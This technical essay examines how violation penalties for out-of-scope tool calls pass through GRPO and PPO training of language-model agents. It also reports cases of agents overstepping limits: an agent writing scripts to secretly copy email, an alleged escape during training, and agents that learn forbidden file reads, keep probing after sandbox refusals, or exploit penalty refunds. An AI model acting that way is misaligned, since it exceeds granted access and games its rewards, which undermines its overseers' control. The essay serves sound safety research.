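# Placing violation penalties in reinforcement learning of language-model agents

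## What happens between a penalty and a change in the model

In a language-model agent, a language model works on a task by calling tools that read files, run commands or search the web, and it receives each tool's reply as further text. Developers train such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce text that scored well. The score often rewards only completing the task, so an agent can learn to succeed by means that the task never permitted. One remedy is a violation penalty, which the designer subtracts from the score when a tool call goes beyond the task's permitted scope.

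Agents do overstep in practice. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to make models resist prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Overstepping can also happen during training. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that an agent escaped during a training session on 20 September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

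A penalty in the reward goes through several steps of arithmetic before it can change what the model does. Each step can enlarge the penalty, dilute it or apply it to the wrong part of the model's output.

### A running example

An agent must repair a failing test in one directory of a code repository. Each complete attempt is an episode. In this example, an episode has 40 calls, and each call includes a tool invocation and the reasoning that leads to it. A call is about 200 tokens (words and word fragments) long, so the agent generates about 8,000 tokens per episode. At call 12, it might read a credentials file outside the directory, which is a violation. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty p of 0.2 if the violation occurs. The total is then 1 for a clean success, 0.8 for a success with the violation, 0 for a clean failure and −0.2 for a failure with the violation.

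Forty calls is an ordinary length for an episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to parts of an episode, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in every situation. The situation, $s_t$, is all the text so far, and the action, $a_t$, is the next token. A model with parameters θ writes that token at that point with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. Training can change these probabilities only by changing θ.

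For agents, the action can also be a whole turn. Zhang points out that credit then has two levels, which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered. A violation is a property of a whole call, such as call 12, in which the agent reads the credentials file, but the update works on tokens. Much of the difficulty in placing a penalty comes from this mismatch.

The return is the sum of rewards from a given point to the end of the episode:

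$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k$$

Usually the only reward arrives at the end of the episode, so every token has the same return, the final score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, define this outcome-only reward as a comparison of the agent's final answer with a reference answer, and note that designers can add signals for individual steps. A violation penalty can be part of the final score or a signal for an individual step.

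### From return to update

Training aims to raise the expected return, $J(\theta)$. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that would make this token more probable in this context, and the return scales the step in that direction. Computing the expectation exactly is infeasible in practice, so REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of the family, estimates it from the returns of sampled episodes. The estimate is right on average but very noisy.

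The formula implies that a penalty affects the update only by changing a weight. The penalty carries no description of what the agent did wrong, and it discourages whichever tokens that weight multiplies. The formula also implies that the model learns only from what it samples. If no episode in a batch opens the credentials file, the penalty is zero throughout the batch and the update contains no information about opening it.

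Now suppose that success paid 11 and failure 10. The task would be the same, but each failed episode would push its own tokens up almost as hard as a success does. Over infinitely many samples this washes out, because probabilities must sum to one and everything cannot rise together. Over eight samples it does not wash out. The cure is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the return, so that only the difference from the usual level counts. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set out the standard proof that the subtraction does no harm. For any baseline that depends on the situation and not on the action taken in it,

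$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline therefore leaves the average update where it was and reduces the noise. The natural choice is the value of the situation, $v(s)$, which is the return the model can expect from there. If $q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect after taking action $a$, then

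$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$$

is the advantage: how much better this action is than what the model would do on average. A positive advantage makes training raise the token's probability and a negative one makes training lower it. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate this number, and a violation penalty has to pass through the estimate to have any effect.

### The GRPO objective

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The method spread because it is efficient and because the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with it, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) recounts. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G episodes $o_1, \dots, o_G$ from the current model, freezes that model's probabilities as $\pi_{old}$, and maximizes

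$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \le G}\ \sum_{t \le n_i} \frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\, n_i}\Big],$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in episode $o_i$ and each token contributes

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\big)-\beta\, D_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big].$$

**The advantage.** GRPO estimates $\hat A_{i,t}$ by comparing an episode with its group. If $r_i$ is the episode's reward, μ the group's mean and σ its standard deviation, then

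$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

for every token t in the episode. Take eight attempts at the repair task, of which four succeed, and leave the penalty out for the moment. The mean is 0.5 and so is σ, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Suppose that one of the successful attempts read the credentials file. Its call 12 gets +1, exactly like the call that fixed the test, and the update makes reading the file more likely. If attempts that read the file fail as often as the others, these accidental pushes cancel over many groups. If the credentials help, they add up, and the agent learns the violation although nobody rewarded it as such.

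Mishra and colleagues describe GRPO as REINFORCE with the group mean as the baseline. (The mean includes the episode's own reward, so it is not quite the action-independent baseline used in the proof. Before the division by σ, this multiplies the expected update by (G−1)/G without changing its direction.) They also note that when all the episodes in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If all eight attempts succeed and all eight read the credentials file, each scores 0.8, which is also the mean, so the penalty has no effect. Dividing by σ also rescales the penalty by an amount that varies from group to group.

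Some pipelines discard uninformative groups beforehand. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it contains both correct and incorrect answers. This loses nothing in pure mathematics. If the same filter were applied unchanged to the repair task, it would discard a group of eight successful attempts, two of which involved reading the credentials file, and so lose a clean comparison between violating and not violating.

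**The clipped ratio.** The factor

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

compares the token's probability under the model now with its probability when the model wrote it, given the prompt q and the text before it. Sampling long episodes is expensive, so designers often make several updates from one batch, and the ratio corrects for the model's having moved in the meantime. The clip then limits how far one batch can take it. With ε at 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage gets no further push from its own term once it has passed 0.12. With a negative advantage the push ends below 0.08. However large the penalty, then, the violating token's own term stops pushing it down at that point, and further suppression has to wait for new samples.

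The clip has no effect when the model is updated only once after each round of sampling, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because the ratio is then exactly 1. *AgentMath* (2025), which applies GRPO to a model that solves mathematics problems with tools, raises the clip's upper limit so that the probabilities of unlikely but useful tokens can increase more.

Dividing by $n_i$ **averages over length**, so every episode has the same total weight however long it runs. In the running example, each token carries 1/8,000 of its episode's weight, so the 200 tokens of call 12 together carry 2.5%. DAPO instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, which gives every token the same weight and long episodes more influence than short ones.

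**The KL term.** The last part charges the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy from before this training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $x = \pi_{ref}/\pi_\theta$ for the token in question, *DeepSeekMath* estimates it as

$$x - \log x - 1,$$

which is zero when the two models agree on the token and positive otherwise. If the current model gives the token half the reference's probability, the estimate is about 0.31; at double the probability it is about 0.19. The coefficient β sets how strongly this charge holds the model to its starting behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, with 64 samples per question. Both *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* drop the term to encourage exploration, so a designer who copies a recent recipe may find no KL penalty in it at all.

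### Tool replies and the mask

GRPO was originally applied to single answers written entirely by the model, whereas an agent's episode alternates between the model's text and tools' replies. *VerlTool* (2025), a framework for training tool-using models, writes an episode as $a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_n$, where each a is text from the model and each o is a tool's reply (o stands for observation here, not a sampled output as in the GRPO formula). The probability of an episode is the product of the model's probabilities for its own text and the environment's probabilities for the replies. Only the model's probabilities depend on θ, so the environment's drop out of the gradient of the logarithm, and the policy gradient has terms only for the model's own tokens.

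Training software has to exclude text the model did not write, because a language model assigns probabilities to any text in front of it. It usually does this with a mask, which marks each token with a one or a zero. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), gives a one to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and a zero to tool results and retrieved passages. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, masked tokens are left out of the ratio and the objective but stay in the model's context, since later calls depend on them. Without the mask, training would teach the model to predict the rows a database returned and reward it for memorizing their contents. According to *VerlTool*, including such tokens can also destabilize training.

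In the running example, the reply to call 12 is the text of the credentials file. The mask excludes that text from the update, so a penalty cannot train the model to avoid or forget the credentials themselves. The penalty can act on the 200 tokens the model wrote to request them, and on the 28 later calls, which the model wrote with the credentials in its context.

### PPO, the alternative with a learned value function

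GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses the same clipped ratio but computes advantages differently. PPO trains a second model, the value function, to predict the return that will follow from any point in the text. Generalized Advantage Estimation combines these predictions with the actual rewards to give each token its own advantage. In the version of PPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, the KL penalty is part of each token's reward and so also affects the advantage, whereas GRPO adds it separately. An accurate value function would help with violations because its prediction would fall when the agent decides to open the credentials file, and the tokens of that decision would get most of the blame even if the penalty came at the end. However, the value function is a second network, typically about as large as the first, and it is hard to train because usually only the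 last token receives a score, while the predictions must be good at all the others. Zhang notes that the quality of these token-level predictions is still disputed.

Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO is poorly suited to tasks with many turns and a reward at each. It subtracts the starting prompt's expected score from the whole episode's return, so a late call gets credit or blame for rewards that came before it. They call the resulting error a bias that grows with the number of steps, and the result is indeed a biased estimate of that call's advantage. But the earlier rewards and the value of the situation the model faced were both settled before it chose the call, so by the proof about baselines above, they add noise to the update without changing its average. In a 40-call episode that noise may still be serious, and it is a better reason than bias for caring where a penalty lands. The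 paper's experiments don't test the claim about many turns, because they use grade-school mathematics problems answered in one turn.

### Three decisions for the designer

The 0.2 penalty for call 12 can apply to the whole episode or to that call alone. If it is subtracted from the episode's total reward, GRPO lowers the advantage of all 8,000 tokens equally, including those of the call that fixed the test. Penalizing only call 12 requires computing a separate advantage for each call, which the formula above does not do.

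The designer can add the penalty to the task reward and normalize the sum using the group's mean and standard deviation, or normalize each separately and then combine them. The penalty's effective weight, meaning its influence on the update relative to the task reward, can differ between the two methods even if the coefficient is 0.2 in both.

If the starting model readily opens stray files, so does the reference policy, and the KL term counteracts the violation penalty. In GRPO the KL term is outside the advantage, so group normalization rescales the violation penalty but not the KL term. The balance between them can therefore vary from group to group, even when p and β are fixed.

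## Deciding what the penalty counts over an episode

If the episode contains one violation, the designer subtracts 0.2. But suppose the agent reads the credentials file at call 12, then uses the credentials at call 20 to edit a shared build configuration that is also outside its directory. The designer now has to decide on a single penalty for two violations.

### Sum, once-only charge and maximum

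Let $c_t$ be the penalty attached to call t, which is zero if the call stays within scope. There are three obvious ways to total these penalties:

| Total | Formula | Extra cost of a second violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t c_t$ | its full penalty, p |
| Once only | p if any call violates, otherwise 0 | nothing |
| Maximum | $\max_t c_t$ | nothing, unless its penalty is larger than the first |

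Taking the maximum penalty over an episode is the same as applying the penalty once, unless some violations carry a larger p than others.

The extra penalty matters because the model's earlier calls are in its context, so it can learn to behave differently after a violation. Suppose the agent has read the credentials and has a 0.5 chance of success, which editing the configuration would raise to 0.6. The edit raises expected task reward by 0.1. Under the sum, it also adds 0.2 to the penalty, so training discourages it. Under the once-only penalty, it adds nothing, so training encourages it, and the agent learns to hold back only until its first violation.

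Penalizing an episode only once also weakens the deterrent at call 12 itself. A plan that needs three violations and raises the chance of success by 0.3 lowers the expected reward if the penalties add up to 0.6, but raises it if the whole plan is penalized only 0.2.

The maximum has the same weakness up to the worst violation so far. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, make this explicit for simulated robots. They carry a running maximum $M_t$ through the episode and charge each step only for the excess,

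$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\ 0),$$

so that the increments add up to the largest single cost. If reading the credentials costs 0.2 and the edit costs 0.5, the edit adds 0.3, and any later violation priced at 0.5 or less is free. Zhao and colleagues have a good reason for using the maximum, but it is a reason that does not carry over to penalties. They impose a limit on it, and a limit on the worst step is also a limit on every other step. A designer who merely subtracts the maximum from the reward gets no such protection.

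One advantage of penalizing an episode only once, however many violations it contains, is that the average is easy to interpret. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) assigns each episode a 1 if it breaks a constraint and a 0 if it does not. The average is then the share of episodes with a violation, and the designer can set a limit on it directly, such as 1%. An average of summed violations is harder to read, because 0.1 per episode could mean one violation in every tenth episode or ten violations in every hundredth.

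Penalizing an episode only once, however many faults it contains, is already common for faults other than violations. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the usual GRPO recipe for tool use, in which an episode loses its whole format reward if it contains any format error. A designer who copies that code for violations will penalize them once per episode without having chosen to.

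The sum is also flawed because it depends on how the agent divides its work into calls. Three commands that each copy a forbidden file receive a total penalty of 0.6, while one command that copies all three receives 0.2, so the model can reduce its penalty by combining commands. The sum has no upper limit either. Ten violations add up to a penalty of 2.0, twice the reward for success, and after group normalization one such outlier also affects the other episodes in its group.

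A capped sum is a reasonable compromise. With a penalty of 0.2 per violation and a cap of 0.6, the first three violations each add to the penalty and only the fourth adds nothing. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) similarly combines the largest excess of authority in the episode with a capped penalty for individual steps, though it leaves comparisons with other ways of calculating the excess to future work. The *hacktrace* (2026) training run also bounds its penalty, subtracting a weighted score between 0 and 1 from the task reward.

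A single call can break several rules at once, so the designer must also decide how to combine penalties within a call. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) takes the maximum across constraints at each step, so that they do not compound and designers can add new ones without retuning the old. That seems right for language-model agents too, because reading the credentials file is one act, even though it may break both a rule about directories and a rule about secrets. The designer can still sum these maximums over calls.

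### Attempts that fail

The penalty should count attempted violations even when the sandbox blocks them. Suppose the model tries to read a forbidden file and the sandbox returns an error instead. The blocked call does no harm, but the update acts on the tokens the model wrote, and those are the same whether or not the sandbox allowed the call.

Suppose that the sandbox blocks nine in ten attempted reads, and that a successful read raises the chance of completing the task from 0.5 to 1. Each attempt then adds 0.05 to the expected reward, before any penalty. If a penalty of 0.2 applies only to successful reads, it averages 0.02 per attempt, so the model still gains by trying. Applying the penalty to every attempt removes that incentive. With a perfect sandbox, a penalty on successful reads would never apply, so the model could keep attempting them throughout training and continue in a deployment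 with weaker controls.

Tu and Tu audit each action before and after execution and keep the higher score for each kind of risk. The first audit catches requests that the sandbox blocks, and the second catches effects that were not apparent from the command.

An agent sometimes discovers a boundary only by running into it, and penalizing an innocent first attempt could make it reluctant to explore in general. The better remedy is to state the permitted scope in the prompt. This concern does not apply to an agent that tries again after a refusal. Summing the penalties counts each retry, whereas a penalty applied only once per episode lets an agent keep probing after the first refusal with no further penalty.

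### When the date of the penalty matters

Having settled the total, the designer must record it somewhere. It seems natural to enter the penalty at call 12, where the violation happened, and to expect call 12 to take the blame. Under the episode-level GRPO described above, this makes no difference whatever. Write episode i's reward as a sum over its calls, $r_i = \sum_t r_{i,t}$, and move the penalty from call 12 to call 40:

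$$(r_{i,12} - p) + r_{i,40} = r_{i,12} + (r_{i,40} - p), \quad \text{so } r_i \text{ is unchanged;}$$

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} \quad \text{depends only on } r_1, \dots, r_G, \text{ so every advantage is unchanged.}$$

The clipped ratio and the KL term contain no rewards, so the whole update is identical. A training log may show −0.2 beside the offending call, but the update spreads that penalty over all 40 calls.

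Discounting is a partial exception, because it makes the size of a penalty depend on when the violation occurs. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines the episode's reward as $\sum_k \gamma^k R_k$, where $R_k$ is the reward at turn k and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 0.2 counts as about 0.177 at call 12 and 0.134 at call 40. With γ at 1, it counts as 0.2 at any call. In either case, the penalty applies equally to every token in the episode.

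The step at which a penalty is placed affects which actions are penalized only if the advantage estimator takes that step into account. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimator with two parts. One part compares total returns across episodes, as GRPO does, and ignores when rewards and penalties occur. The other finds environment states that recur within a group and compares the actions taken there by their return from that step onwards. In a 40-call episode, a penalty placed at call 12 enters these per-step returns for calls 1 to 12 only, while a penalty placed at the end enters them for all 40 calls. Without discounting, the penalty lowers call 12's return by the same amount either way, so the placement changes only the returns of the 28 later calls.

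Some evidence suggests that such estimators help. Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search in one turn and answer a question in the next. Standard GRPO, with all rewards merged into one total, reached an exact-match score of 0.33 on the validation set, while a variant with a separate advantage for each turn reached 0.50.

I don't think this is a clean test of reward timing, because the variant also normalizes the search and answer rewards separately, which changes their relative weight. Both methods already had the maximum score for executing the search tool, so the gain was mostly in the final answer. The experiment also rewarded good turns, and a penalty for a rare bad turn may behave differently.

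### Ending the episode at the violation

The training software can instead stop the episode at call 12 and score it as it stands, without subtracting anything. The implicit penalty is the reward the agent could still have earned, which is the value $v(s)$ of continuing. This penalty is 0.7 if the agent had a 0.7 chance of success, and zero if the episode was bound to fail.

A violation can even increase the agent's total reward. Suppose the designer also subtracts 0.01 per call to keep episodes short. In a hopeless episode, the 28 calls after call 12 would reduce the total by 0.28, and a violation that ends the episode avoids that loss. Unless the agent can give up without a penalty, training would then teach it to violate in order to end the episode.

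*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a robotics paper, argues strongly for terminating the episode at a violation, because when any violation is certain to eliminate all later reward, no admissible trade-off against task return remains. A detected violation indeed cannot lead to later task reward, but the deterrent is only as large as the reward at stake. In the repair task, a terminated episode scores 0, the same as an honest failure, so GRPO gives the model no reason to prefer the honest failure. If all eight attempts fail and one of them ended in a violation, every advantage is zero. Adding a penalty of 0.2 to the termination makes the violating attempt score lower than the honest failures.

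Papers also disagree about whether the agent should see what follows a violation. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that it need not, because an ideal policy never breaks the constraints, and that ending bad episodes early speeds up learning. *CaT* (2024), which studies legged robots, objects that an agent whose episodes always end at the violation never learns to recover from one. This objection matters for language-model agents because they will sometimes overstep, and should then stop using any credentials involved and report what happened.

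*CaT*'s own method makes the loss of future reward probabilistic and lets the simulation continue. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reduces the weight of later reward without resetting the simulator. In the repair task, where the only reward comes at the end, a factor of 0.8 per violation would reduce the reward for success to 0.8 after one violation and 0.64 after two. This matches the fine of 0.2 for a successful episode with one violation, but it would not penalize violations in failed episodes, whose reward is already 0. Under episode-level GRPO, the method also gives no special credit for recovery, because the later calls share the episode's single advantage.

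Physically stopping the episode has the useful side effect of increasing the weight on each call made before the stop. Because GRPO averages over length, call 12 carries 8.3% of the weight in a 12-call episode, compared with 2.5% in the full episode.

### Why potential-based shaping cannot serve as a penalty

Designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, and they worry that the additions will distort the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form that is safe in this respect. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for each transition. Over an episode of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the sum telescopes:

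$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If every final state has zero potential, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this term is the same for every policy from a given starting state. It therefore cannot change which policy is best.

This guarantee defeats the purpose of a violation penalty. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 0 before any violation and −0.2 afterwards. The agent loses 0.2 at call 12 but regains it when the episode ends, because the potential must return to zero. Under episode-level GRPO, even the update is exactly what it would have been with no penalty, because all episodes in a group start from the same prompt and subtracting the group mean removes the constant they share.

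Leaving out the refund gives a total of −0.2 for any episode with a violation, the same as a once-only penalty, but loses the guarantee that the best policy is preserved. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats the leftover final potential as a bias because it depends on where the agent ends up, but a penalty is meant to depend on that. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only potential-based transition rewards are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Tu and Tu accordingly say that they deliberately left their penalty terms outside the potential-based form.

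A designer can recreate the refund by accident. Suppose the agent is penalized 0.2 for copying a forbidden file and rewarded 0.2 for deleting the copy. This amounts to a potential of −0.2 while the copy exists, and an agent that always cleans up can copy any file with no net penalty, even though deleting a copy does not undo having read it. If the refund were 0.3, each round of copying and deleting would earn a net reward of 0.1, and the agent could repeat it to earn more. A refund smaller than the penalty rewards cleaning up while still leaving a net penalty for the violation.

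## Charging the penalty at the end of the episode

The simplest way to apply a violation penalty is to subtract it from the final score when the episode ends. Training code often assigns the task reward at that point already, so adding the penalty takes one subtraction. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, assigns the whole reward to the agent's last token and zero to every earlier token.

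### One advantage for 40 calls

In the earlier group of eight attempts at the repair task, four succeeded, and one of those four read the credentials file at call 12. With the penalty of 0.2, the group's mean reward is 0.475 and its standard deviation is 0.479.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean successes | 1 | +1 | +1.10 |
| One success with the violation | 0.8 | +1 | +0.68 |
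| Four clean failures | 0 | −1 | −0.99 |

Every token of the violating attempt gets an advantage of +0.68, not just the 2.5% that belong to call 12. The penalty weakens the encouragement to read the file but doesn't remove it. In this group, p would have to exceed 4/7, about 0.57, for the violating attempt to fall below the mean and its tokens to get a negative advantage.

The opposite error also occurs. If all eight attempts succeed and one reads the file, only that attempt scores below the mean. The update then discourages all 40 of its calls, including the one that fixed the test. *STEP* (2025) describes the same problem with ordinary task rewards, where the update discourages correct steps because the episode failed. An outcome score can rank episodes, as *TRACE* (2026) puts it, but cannot separate the useful calls from the harmful ones within an episode.

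### Why the blame is right on average

These errors mostly cancel over many groups. Suppose that at call 12 the model sometimes reads the credentials file and sometimes runs the tests, and that the choice has no effect on success. Attempts that read the file then score 0.2 less on average, so the tokens that request the file get a lower average advantage than the tokens that run the tests. Because the probabilities of the possible calls must sum to one, the call with the lower advantage becomes less likely even when both advantages are positive, like the +0.68 and +1.10 in the table.

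Among the other 39 calls, those after the violation, such as call 30, cannot change the penalty, so it acts as a baseline and adds nothing to their average update. The penalty also adds nothing on average to the update for an earlier call, such as call 5, unless that call changed the chance of a violation. If call 5 was a search for files with "password" in their names, it did change that chance, and part of the penalty is correctly attributed to it.

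GRPO complicates this, because the mean and the standard deviation that it uses both include the episode's own reward. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, prove a version of the result that covers this case. They call a situation routine if the episode's return has the same probability distribution whichever call the model makes there. Hold the other attempts in the group fixed. The average advantage is then some number m that is the same for every possible call a, so

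$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\, u_t \mid s\big] = m \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = m\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

where $u_t$ is short for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction that makes call t more probable.

The whole distribution has to match, not just the mean. An even gamble between 0 and 1 has the same mean as a certain 0.5, but dividing by σ can give the two different average advantages. The proof also doesn't cover a call that affects success but not the violation, such as the repair itself. Training changes the probability of such a call according to its effect on success, and the penalty slightly alters the size of that change because σ also depends on the penalty.

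### What the other 39 calls cost in noise

A contribution that averages zero still varies from episode to episode. Consider the penalty by itself, and suppose that only call 12 affects it. Charging the whole episode contributes $\hat A \sum_{t=1}^{40} u_t$ to the update, while charging only the violating call contributes $\hat A\, u_{12}$. The two have the same average. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives how the variance grows with the number of turns, and for 40 calls its formula gives

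$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\hat A \sum_{t=1}^{40} u_t\Big) \approx 40\, \mathrm{Var}(\hat A)\, \mathrm{Var}(u), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat A\, u_{12}\big) \approx \mathrm{Var}(\hat A)\, \mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Averaging over N episodes divides either variance by N, so charging the whole episode takes about 40 times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

The derivation assumes that the advantage is only weakly correlated with the direction of any single call, that the directions of different calls are uncorrelated, and that they vary by similar amounts. The second is barely an assumption, since the direction of a later call averages zero whatever came before it. The third is the weakest, because a call that the model makes with near certainty has a direction close to zero and adds almost no noise. An agent that makes most of its calls this way is therefore affected less than the factor of 40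 suggests. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that rare calls, by contrast, can produce disproportionately large gradients, because the update uses the logarithm of the probability.

Pernot and Retault reach a similar figure with a different argument. They define the decision density ρ as the share of turns that affect the return, and show that the signal-to-noise advantage of crediting single turns grows like $\rho^{-1/2}$ if the value function is perfect. If one turn in 40 affects the return, the advantage is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of episodes, matching this advantage by adding episodes would again take 40 times as many. They treat this scaling as an upper limit for real tasks.

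The prediction was then tested on a small transformer that had to choose the right doors in an artificial maze, with a variable number of irrelevant choices in between. The signal-to-noise ratio was 2.3 times as high with turn-level credit when every turn mattered, and 17.4 times as high when one turn in 51 mattered. The fitted exponent was −0.508, against a predicted −0.5. The gap was far smaller in training. With one decisive turn in 51, the episode-level method needed about 2.1 times as many training steps to reach the target, and with every turn decisive the two methods needed about the same number. The factor of 40 therefore describes how precisely a batch measures the right direction, but it poorly predicts how much longer training will take, since a model can make progress by following a noisy direction. The turn-level method in the training runs also had an imperfect value function,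 which narrows the gap.

Some of the noise reaches call 12 whichever tokens the designer updates. The return of an episode, measured from what the model could expect at the start, splits into

$$R - v(s_1) = \sum_{k=1}^{40} A(s_k, a_k) + \text{luck in the tools' replies},$$

and the credit that belongs to call 12 is one term of this sum. *RTPO* (2026) makes the same point about groups. By the twelfth call, one attempt may have found the bug while another is still looking in the wrong file, so the group's mean is not a fair standard for either of them. As with the bias that Mishra and colleagues describe, the mismatch adds noise without changing the average update.

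In the running example, if half of all attempts succeed, the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the violation changes the reward by only 0.2. It takes about $(2 \times 0.5 / 0.2)^2 = 25$ violating attempts for their average reward to lie two standard errors below that of clean attempts. If one attempt in eight violates, that is 200 attempts, or 25 groups of eight.

### Longer episodes get a weaker push per token

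GRPO's original loss averages over an episode's tokens, so it weights each token's gradient by the episode's advantage divided by its length, $\hat A_i / n_i$. A violating episode that runs to 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000 may have the same advantage, but each token gets half the weight. Call 12's share of the episode's weight falls from 2.5% to 1.25%. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss for agents that act over several turns.

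The division also disturbs the cancellation described above, which Pernot and Retault prove for an estimator without the division. Suppose the agent has read the credentials and the attempt is failing. It can stop and report the failure, or keep trying for another 40 calls without success. The reward is −0.2 either way. But when the advantage is negative, training discourages the tokens that prolong the episode half as much as the tokens that end it, so it favours prolonging bad episodes. When the advantage is positive, it favours finishing early. DAPO largely removes this effect by using a single divisor for the whole group.

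Episodes do sometimes lengthen under this kind of training. In an *Agentic ESOpt* experiment, agents solved Sudoku puzzles with 15 empty cells and could fill at most one cell per turn. The agent trained with GRPO was using all 45 allowed turns by training step 60. The agent trained with the paper's own method, which changes all the model's parameters at random and keeps the changes that score well, ended at 15.4 turns. *Agentic ESOpt* attributes the longer episodes to GRPO's difficulty in assigning credit over many turns, but notes that its diagnostics do not fully prove this. Length division could also lengthen episodes. The GRPO agent also sampled its actions more randomly during training, at a temperature of 1 versus 0.7, which makes wasted turns more likely.

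### Delayed penalties under PPO

PPO does not spread a final penalty evenly. Its generalized advantage estimation starts from the surprise at each step, which is the reward received plus the change in the value function's prediction V. It then adds up the later surprises with decreasing weight:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \kappa^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The decay κ (usually written λ, a letter that stands for a multiplier elsewhere here) is often 0.95, and the formula leaves out discounting.

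Suppose first that each step is a whole call and that the value function does not account for the penalty. The prediction error of −0.2 then occurs at call 40, 28 calls after the violation at call 12. Call 12 receives $0.95^{28}$, or about 0.24, of that error, which is −0.048. Later calls receive more, up to the full −0.2 at call 40, even though that call may have been a harmless closing summary.

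Now suppose the value function has learned that reading the file leads to a penalty. Its prediction falls by 0.2 at call 12, so call 12 gets the full −0.2 immediately. The penalty at call 40 matches the prediction, so the closing summary gets none of it. If the value function has learned only half of the penalty, call 12 gets −0.1 directly and another −0.024 from the end of the episode.

Language-model training usually applies the decay to each token. With 5,600 tokens between the end of call 12 and the end of the episode, the decay multiplies the penalty by $0.95^{5600}$, or about $10^{-125}$, so assigning blame to the call depends entirely on the value function. Even a good value function's prediction has to fall at the right moment. If the agent decides in its reasoning to read the file, 100 tokens before it writes the file's path, and the prediction falls only at the path, the decision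 gets about 0.6% of the blame.

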